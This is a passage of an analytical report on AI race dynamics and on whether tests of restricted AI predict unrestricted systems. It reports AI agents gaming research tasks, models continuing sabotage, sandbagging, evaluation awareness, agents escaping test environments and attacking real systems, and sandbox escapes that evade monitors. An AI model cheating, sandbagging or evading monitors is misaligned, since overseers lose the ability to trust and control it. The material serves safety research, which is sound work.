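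Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, started with 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an older one, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper instead of its predecessor. They treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as versions of one breakthrough. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for instance, both reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems within about a year. A few breakthroughs had far more duplicates than the rest. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, but they studied only breakthroughs that somebody made, so they could not have detected any that everybody missed.

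Automated searches can also count several papers by the same authors as independent discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports a check of 80 papers, 64 of which shared a discovery with another paper. In 30 of those 64, the same authors had spread their findings over several publications.

### How often, and how soon

To estimate how common duplicates are, researchers need a sample that includes discoveries made only once. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Hill and Stein found that more than one team had worked independently on 2.9 per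 cent of the proteins in a database that covers nearly all of structural biology. The figure for patents is much lower. Even if every formal dispute over who invented something first involved a true duplicate, duplicates would make up only 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

Clancy converts these figures into the chance that someone else would make a discovery if the original discoverer gave up. If that chance is 2 to 3 per cent a year, it is more likely than not that nobody makes the discovery within 20 years. But important problems attract more people. The most popular group of related proteins in Hill and Stein's data had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. For an important discovery, Clancy uses an illustrative chance of 10 per cent a year, which lowers the probability that nobody makes it within 20 years to 12 per cent.

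For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter took about 190 important inventions from a Wikipedia list covering 1800 to 1970 and searched the history of each for other inventors. For 105, he found at least one other person who had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent, more than one effort succeeded or came close. A typical example is the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented independently in the 1930s.

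Potter's sample leaves out minor inventions, which would probably have fewer duplicates, and he admits that independence is hard to establish. Thomas Hancock, for example, developed a way to vulcanise rubber only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's and working out how it was made. Potter tried to exclude such cases, but a developer worried about rivals should count them, because a copied AI is as dangerous as an independently invented one.

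The 2 or 3 per cent figure is much too low for powerful AI, which, unlike a randomly chosen research topic, was obviously important in advance and has many well-funded groups working on it. That figure would make *r*, the monthly chance that a rival launches an unbounded AI, about 0.002. Even Clancy's 10 per cent corresponds to only 0.009. Potter's 38 per cent can't be converted to a monthly chance, because it measures how often a second inventor turned up, not how long it took.

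### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is a better-documented case of one developer catching up with another. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, in August 1949. Soviet scientists did their own research, and they were helped by spying and by knowing that a bomb was possible.

Spying is the easiest of these to identify. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet designers copied it for their first test. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without this information the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. On that estimate, spying shortened the Soviet Union's lag behind the United States from six or seven years to four.

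Even with stolen drawings, the Soviet Union still needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Its physicists could also design a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested one that was lighter and more powerful than the copy.

The effect of just knowing that a bomb was possible is harder to isolate. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The bombing of Hiroshima confirmed that a bomb was possible, and within two weeks Stalin had put the Soviet project under a special committee with enormous resources. Holloway's estimate excludes the effect of spying but not the effect of Hiroshima, so it doesn't show how long the Soviet Union would have taken if it had never learned that the American bomb worked.

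Just knowing that an atomic bomb could be built seems to have helped Werner Heisenberg work out how. He was one of a group of German physicists whom the British were holding in a country house, several of whom did not at first believe the reports from Hiroshima. About a week later Heisenberg, who had worked on Germany's unsuccessful nuclear programme throughout the war, gave the others a lecture that explained the bomb roughly correctly, although the reports had contained few technical details.

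A developer that tests a limited AI faces a similar problem. If the ball-painting AI from the LessWrong thread had engineered a bacterium to make red dye, and its makers had announced this, every rival would have learned that such an AI was possible. Keeping quiet would have avoided that, although people can also infer something from a sudden silence, as Flerov did.

### Measured gaps in AI

AI developers now follow one another so closely that researchers measure the gaps in months. Most measurements compare closed models, available only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

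The usual method is to give open and closed models the same tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag by taking a leading open model's release date and subtracting the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well. The research group Epoch AI uses a combined score from many tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It lists its results for general ability and for hacking in *Open-weight models*.

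The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short, narrow tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer exercises, in which a model works its way through a simulated network, it was only about as good as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

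| Follower and leader | Ability | Period | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed | General | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed | Hacking | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight behind closed | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
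| Chinese behind US | General | Average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

It is unclear whether the gaps are closing. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a slightly larger general gap than Epoch had found the previous autumn. AISI found that the hacking gap, which was 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, had narrowed. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

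Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) gives an example of how quickly impressions of China's lag can change. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. But those benchmarks did not necessarily test dangerous hacking, and the lag Epoch measured in October, based on a Chinese model, was still within Amodei's range.

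The gaps between the leading American companies are much shorter. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were released within eight weeks of each other in early 2026, and all score about 156 in Epoch AI's data. In a single month, AISI also saw some of its largest jumps ever in hacking ability from two companies' models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the leader is one of these companies, its nearest rival is probably another American company weeks behind.

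These figures are less precise than they look. Epoch gives GPT-5.5 a score of 158, with a margin of error from about 155 to 166. For Kimi K2.6, the best open model in the same data, the margin is 148 to 159, so the two ranges overlap.

The method is also retrospective. It measures how long ago the leader had the follower's current score, which may differ from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current score. In early 2026 the best open models were four months and 8 points behind the best closed models. OpenAI had needed more than eight months to gain 8 points, between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The measured lag was shorter because the best closed models had improved unusually fast in the preceding months. An open developer that improved at OpenAI's average pace would need more than eight months to gain the same 8 points.

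### How rivals catch up

Rivals can do the research themselves, but it takes computing power, and many of them have little. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. The two Chinese companies are nevertheless only months behind, which suggests that they either use their computing power very efficiently or draw heavily on the leaders' work.

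Publication is the most open way for researchers to learn about each other's work, but wars have cut it off. Clancy reports that during the First World War, scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and the topics that the two sides studied drifted apart. Clancy also describes how, after the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on it. So secrecy can preserve a lead for decades when few people on the other side are interested in the same problem. It is probably less effective at preserving a lead in AI, where everyone wants much the same thing.

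An open-weight release shares more than a paper does because it includes a working system. From then on, any group with enough hardware can use that system, including groups that could not have built it.

Staff who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. This transfer is hard to measure in AI, but it also happened with the atomic bomb. The United States stopped sharing nuclear information with Britain in 1946, but British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos had already gone home with what they knew, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

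A company can distill a stronger model using only its outputs, without the developer's staff or secrets. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones partly by doing this on a large scale and partly by getting around American limits on chip exports. It estimates that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both. Anthropic competes with these companies and is advocating for these policies, which is reason for some caution about its estimate. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, which is at the bottom of Anthropic's range.

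Distillation only works if the rival can get outputs from the model, so some of the limits that make an AI safer to test also make it harder to copy. Rivals get nothing to train on from a scope-limited AI that stays inside its makers' laboratory, and little from one that answers only a few narrow questions.

Someone who stole the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, could catch up almost immediately. They could also avoid some of the model's limits, because a sandbox, a list of approved users or a filter on outputs is on the developer's computers, not in the file. The file would include any limits trained into the model, but Anthropic notes that once anyone can download a model, they can remove its safeguards.

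As costs fall, more rivals can afford to compete. According to Axios, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, thinks cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer match the best AI within a year. This supports Yudkowsky's view that an agreement among the leading developers would only gain time unless it also stopped progress elsewhere. But these savings apply to using a model rather than developing one, so they matter most after someone has released or stolen a capable model.

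### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors, and Anthropic expects this to lengthen the leader's head start. More computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and better models run more experiments. A company with a tenth of the computing power could not easily keep up. But once a leader sells its research agents, followers can use them too, and open-weight agents are released a few months later.

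How AI affects a head start depends on whose research it speeds up. Suppose a follower is six months of ordinary work behind the leader. If AI makes research twice as fast at both companies, the follower reaches each point three months after the leader. The gap in ability stays the same, but the leader has half as long to run tests before a rival appears.

If the leader becomes four times as fast and the follower only twice as fast, the follower still reaches the leader's present position in three months. But for a capability requiring another 24 months of ordinary work, the leader takes 6 months and the follower 15, so the head start grows to nine months. Automation can therefore shorten the head start for capabilities that already exist and lengthen it for those further off, provided the leader stays faster.

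A shorter head start does less harm if AI also speeds up testing. Under the stopping rule derived earlier, doubling both the speed of testing and the rate at which rivals arrive halves the best testing time but leaves the chance of a good outcome unchanged. But safety testing may not speed up as much as capability research.

### What unreleased models hide

Nearly all the measured gaps are based on release dates, but developers finish models before releasing them and never release some models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Epoch's data include an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind, marked "unreleased" and without a score.

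If the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does, its true lead is larger than the measured one. For example, if the leader tests each model for three months before release and the follower releases immediately, a measured lead of four months is a true lead of seven. But the follower may be holding models back too. Anthropic observes that Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models to themselves. If so, the gap between open and closed models overstates how far behind China is.

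A developer knows about its own unreleased models but can only guess at its rivals', so it tends to think its lead is safer than it is. Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that race in secret suggests why a developer should worry about this error.

### From months to a rate

To calculate when to stop testing, we have to turn these catch-up times into a value for *r*. If a rival is equally likely to arrive in any month, *r* is 1 divided by the average wait in months.

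| Catch-up time | Monthly rate *r* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 49 months | 0.02 | Soviet atomic bomb |
| 12 months | 0.08 | China, if American companies halted |
| 6 months | 0.17 | Open-weight models' hacking ability |
| 4 months | 0.25 | Open-weight models' general ability |

With the invented numbers used earlier, the best testing times for these rates would be about 16, 6, 3 and 1 months. The rates of independent rivals add up. Three rivals that would each take 12 months on average have a combined rate of 0.25 per month, so the first arrives after about four months on average.

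The conversion assumes a constant rate, which poorly describes a rival that follows with a fixed lag. At a constant rate of 0.17, a rival has a 15 per cent chance of arriving in the first month, a 39 per cent chance of arriving within three months, and a 14 per cent chance of still not having arrived after a year. A rival with a fixed six-month lag would always arrive at the end of the sixth month.

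This changes the advice, as it did with Gan's 12-month deadline. With the fixed six-month lag, a developer should test for nearly the whole six months, but at the constant rate it should stop after about three. At a constant rate, the expected wait for a rival also stays the same however long none has appeared, whereas with a fixed lag it gets shorter every month.

Open-weight models seem to match the leaders after a lag rather than at a constant rate. The average lag has stayed between three and seven months, and followers have seldom matched a leader immediately. A developer concerned only about those models could reasonably treat the first month or two as fairly safe and become more cautious later. A constant rate, possibly a high one, better describes the uncertainty about the leading American companies, because they overtake each other so often that any of them might be ahead in private.

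### Matching a benchmark and launching an unbounded AI

All of these AI figures concern test scores, and a rival can match a model's score without building as good a model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, because they have qualities that benchmarks do not capture well. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, recall the excitement over R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, but say no one used it for economically valuable work. They think the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the same programming jobs as the closed ones. By that standard, open developers took well over a year longer to catch up than the excitement about R1 suggested.

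AISI's results for GLM-5.2 support the same conclusion. The model's lag was four months on short tasks and seven months on long ones, and an unbounded AI would have to carry out plans much longer than either. If the lag keeps growing with task length, benchmark gaps understate how long a rival would need to build one.

Past gaps also occurred when followers could see roughly how the leaders had succeeded. If the first unbounded AI depends on an idea that its makers keep secret, rivals might need years to match it, as the Soviet Union would have without Fuchs's spying. But several companies could match it within weeks if it needs only more computing power and methods that everyone already uses.

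Some rivals that catch up may also decide not to launch. If half of them hold back, *r* is half of what the catch-up time implies. The fraction that would hold back can't be estimated from the measurements, because they include only models that developers chose to release as products, usually with restrictions.

Finally, a rival does not have to equal the leader to be dangerous. Suppose an AI can cause a catastrophe once it reaches a certain level of ability, and the leader passed that level three months ago. A rival six months behind the leader is then only three months from reaching it. The leader may not know this, because it kept its own AI limited and never saw what an unlimited one could do.

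## Tests of whether limited systems show how unlimited ones behave

A developer that tests a limited AI hopes to learn about an unlimited one that it has not yet run. The tested system is usually weaker. It may also be confined, so that its actions have little effect on the world, and it may realise that it is in a test. The AI that could cause a catastrophe would be strong and unconfined, and it would have good reason to think that its actions had real consequences.

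Researchers can't safely remove all of these differences, because doing so would create the dangerous system itself. But they can remove one at a time and check whether their findings still hold. For example, they can develop a remedy on a small model and try it on a larger one, or compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use.

### Failures that a weak system would not show

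Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that many alignment problems will not appear naturally in systems weak enough to be safe. For example, an AI might seize power only if it thought it had at least an even chance of success. While it was weak, it would see no such chance and would behave exactly as a loyal AI would. Researchers could test it 1,000 times without seeing an attempt. They could then say with 95 per cent confidence that it misbehaves less than about 0.3 per cent of the time, but only in situations like the ones they tested, none of which gave it a real chance of success.

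In his reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano accepted that developers must succeed on their first try at building an AI able to take over. But he argued that they can learn beforehand, because researchers can build small versions of the failures they fear and test which remedies work. If abilities grow gradually, an AI might also try to deceive its makers before it is good at doing so.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), an OpenAI study, gives both men some support. It examines the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model at different stages of training. "Metagaming" means reasoning about how someone grades or monitors a task, rather than about the task itself. During training meant only to make o3 more capable, the share of alignment tests in which it wrote that it might be in one rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. OpenAI had not trained it on alignment tests. So a potentially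 dangerous habit emerged as the model's ability grew, and tests of an earlier version would mostly have missed it. But the researchers could still see the habit in the model's reasoning, and they want to use that to check their detection methods while they can.

The effect of the later safety training is harder to interpret. In a test that pushes the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples between the end of capability training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The researchers do not yet know whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In another test, where the model learns that a high score will stop OpenAI from deploying it, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

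### Weak teachers and stronger students

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to study the gap in ability by itself, using a weak model to stand in for people and a strong one to stand in for an AI whose work people cannot fully check. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, they trained a GPT-4-level model using only the answers of a GPT-2-level model, mistakes included. The strong model outperformed the weak one, recovering a substantial part of the difference in performance between them.

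Researchers measure this as the fraction of the performance gap recovered. If the teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right, and the student would get 80 per cent after training on correct answers, the gap is 20 points. A student that reaches 75 per cent with only the weak teacher's help has recovered three quarters of the gap.

The student can outperform its teacher because it already knows a great deal from pre-training, its earlier training on large amounts of data. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified mathematical setting that pre-training makes this possible, and that the student improves at first and then stalls at a limit set by the teacher's bias. The student may learn the teacher's consistent mistakes, whereas random ones can cancel out over many examples. For instance, if people consistently preferred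 answers that sound confident, a stronger AI might learn to sound confident whether or not it was right.

One remedy is to ignore the teacher when it is probably wrong. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a second program learns to predict which of the weak teacher's answers are reliable, and the student trains only on those. The student can then teach a stronger student, and so on. This chain works better than having the first teacher train the strongest student directly. But the program needs a small set of examples with known correct answers, which people may not be able to supply for tasks beyond their own ability.

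The student has no motive to mislead its teacher in any of these experiments, so they provide evidence about the gap in ability but not about what a strong AI would do if it wanted its teacher to believe something false.

### AI agents as safety researchers

Anthropic gave the same problem to nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed their own ideas, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings on a forum (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). A small open model had to teach one with eight times as many parameters to judge which of two chat replies is better, and the agents had to find ways to recover more of the gap. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 per cent. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

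The agents' methods worked less well elsewhere. Their best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics but 47 per cent in coding, which was still double what the human-tuned methods achieved. Their second-best recovered 75 per cent in mathematics and made the coding results worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also report testing one of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

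The researchers tried only one idea at that scale, and they suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's existing knowledge, which would be fixable. But they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with, so a large gain on a small model is weak evidence of a gain on a large one.

The agents also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and had the student choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. Another, asked to predict whether a piece of code was correct, ran the code and used the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Limiting how often agents could submit results stopped the cheating only when they were allowed about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

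Cheating can also hide how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, began to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can handle. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the model's attempts to cheat. The model tried to cheat more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. A developer that cannot tell how capable its limited system is will find it hard to estimate how much more capable the unlimited one would be.

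A later study by Anthropic had more success with larger models. Claude agents worked separately on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. Depending on the failure, they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the "safety gap" between a model's original result and a perfect one on public tests. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

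Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and found one that closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. This is better evidence than the April trial provided that a weaker system can help align a stronger one at production scale. However, the tests covered only failures that already had a benchmark, and Anthropic did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

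The agents' honesty matters too, as it would for a Scientist AI doing safety research. A monitor found attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from the later study, or 2.4 per cent. AISI looked for deliberate sabotage of safety research, which would be worse, and found no case in which a model started it unprompted. When AISI placed models in the middle of sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7.

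### Flaws that researchers put in on purpose

Researchers can study a failure that seldom occurs naturally by starting the sabotage for the model, or by training a flaw into a model and seeing whether others can find it. In December 2025, AISI published the results of a game that tested ten methods for detecting "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team trained some models to sandbag, and a second team could not reliably tell them from ordinary models.

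This kind of experiment can show that a detection method fails, because the first team knows which models have the flaw. It is less useful for showing that a method will work on a real case, because a flaw that arises on its own in a stronger model may look quite different from one that researchers trained in. The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) disagreed about how much staged misalignment reveals and whether training against it carries over to real use.

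### From tests to ordinary use

Developers can at least check whether tests predict how a model behaves after release, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did with OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They compared how often it misbehaved in these replies with how often it did after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

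The method correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 behaviours that became at least one and a half times more or less common, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Predicted and actual rates were closely correlated (r = 0.91). The model suspected a test about as rarely as it did in ordinary use.

For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. It predicted one form of cheating in 1.7 replies per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model, which engineers could probably reduce.

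So tests can predict common misbehaviour when both the model and its conversations closely resemble earlier ones. An unbounded AI would differ much more from its predecessor, and the behaviour that matters most might happen only once.

### Tests that did not stay confined

Researchers can safely watch a strong system fail only if it stays confined. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that, according to chief executive Sam Altman, the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The incident involved thousands of agents, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies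 can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

Anthropic reported similar trouble in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. Anthropic found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

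AISI had its own incident that summer, while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

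Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing a model's bad behaviour in a test just because the model seems to think that nothing is real. The incident supports them, because the same mistaken belief led the model to attack real people. Bad behaviour in a limited system is therefore fairly strong evidence of how an unlimited one would behave. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, since a system may behave well only because it is confined or too weak to do anything else.

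Researchers could learn a lot from incidents like these, but it would take time. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what had happened. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require interviews with staff, searches of the training data, complete transcripts and access to every model involved. Ideally, investigators could also remove parts of the training data to find which ones caused the behaviour.

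### Models that suspect a test

A model that can recognise a test could behave well in it and badly elsewhere. In the research behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

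A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. Investigators used readings of the model's internal activity to link awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. However, cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

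Other experiments disagree about how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work by the research group Apollo, describes removing the passages in which a model reasoned that it was in a test. The model then did more covert things, which suggests that awareness had been improving its behaviour. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for changed their scores significantly, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong.

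These results are compatible if a model responds to what it thinks the testers want. It does better than it would in real use when it guesses correctly, and may do worse when it guesses wrongly. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest differences in the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. Developers therefore cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that every test result is too good.

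In the worst case, a model's awareness that it is being tested could make tests far less informative. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs in which it does not suspect a test, and in none of the others. If it never suspected a test, 29 runs would give testers a 95 per cent chance of catching it misbehaving. If it suspected one in 96 per cent of runs, they would need about 750 runs for the same chance.

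Models' awareness of being tested also makes it hard to know whether a remedy worked. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in the follow-up to AISI's incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement. If the explanation is training, the developer has reduced the risk, but if it is awareness, the risk may be as high as before and the tests have become worse at detecting it.

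Reading a model's reasoning helps to separate these explanations, but it may not help for much longer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report on AISI's research, finds that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Previous models could do this only for problems that would take up to about 6 minutes.

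The same research tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

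### How fast testing lowers the risk

These experiments suggest that *k*, the speed at which testing reduces risk in the worked calculation, depends on how fast researchers can fix the limited system they test and how much of the fix carries over to an unlimited one.

AI agents may make the first part very fast. The agents closed 65 per cent of a safety gap in 60 hours, as measured by scores on known failures, but nobody has shown that the risk of catastrophe falls in proportion to those scores. If it did, *k* would be about 13 a month instead of the illustrative 0.10, and with a rival arrival rate *r* of 0.10, the developer would need only about 11 days of testing.

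How much carries over could matter more. The table uses the same invented numbers as the earlier calculation, in which launching immediately gives a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome. In one case, only half of each month's improvement carries over, so *k* falls to 0.05. In another, half of the initial risk comes from failures that a limited system never shows. Testing cannot reduce that part, so the floor *m* rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

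| What carries over | Best testing time, *r* = 0.02 | Good outcome | Best testing time, *r* = 0.10 | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All improvements | 16 months | 73% | 5 months | 57% |
| Half of each month's improvement | 21 months | 66% | 4 months | 52% |
| Nothing on half of the initial risk | 15 months | 62% | 4 months | 52% |

If rivals are fast, either problem reduces the benefit of testing from 7 percentage points to about 2. Either problem also reduces the benefit when rivals are slow, but testing is still well worth doing.

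Hidden failures also make the developer overconfident. Suppose tests can't detect half of the initial risk and the developer doesn't know this. At *r* = 0.02, the developer tests for 16 months and concludes that its AI has a 14 per cent chance of causing a disaster, when the real figure is 30 per cent. It might then reject a common rule that it would have accepted if it had known the true risk.

Escapes from test environments are a further reason to test for less time, or to spend some of the time on better confinement.

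People who run this research at the leading companies don't describe it as close to finished. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. Neither gives a figure for *k*, but both statements suggest the research is not yet keeping up with the systems.

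A developer could estimate how well test results from one model apply to the next by using them to predict the new model's behaviour, then checking the predictions after release, as Williams and colleagues did. A series of accurate predictions would justify more confidence in predictions about the next model, provided it was not much more capable or much less restricted than earlier ones.

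## How a restricted AI was used for defence before rivals caught up

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before anyone else had a similar AI. This was an attempt to use a restricted AI to help people withstand the AIs that others build, which was only hypothetical in the earlier arguments.

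### Who had access, and for how long

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. In return, partners would share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

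The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It had found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers had fixed both by the time of the announcement.

At first Anthropic said only that similar abilities would soon spread, while defending the world's software might take years. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), it said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. It also added about 150 organisations to the project, from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications.

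A few hundred organisations can protect far more people than they employ. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every customer who installs the update benefits, including those outside Project Glasswing. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

### More flaws than people could fix

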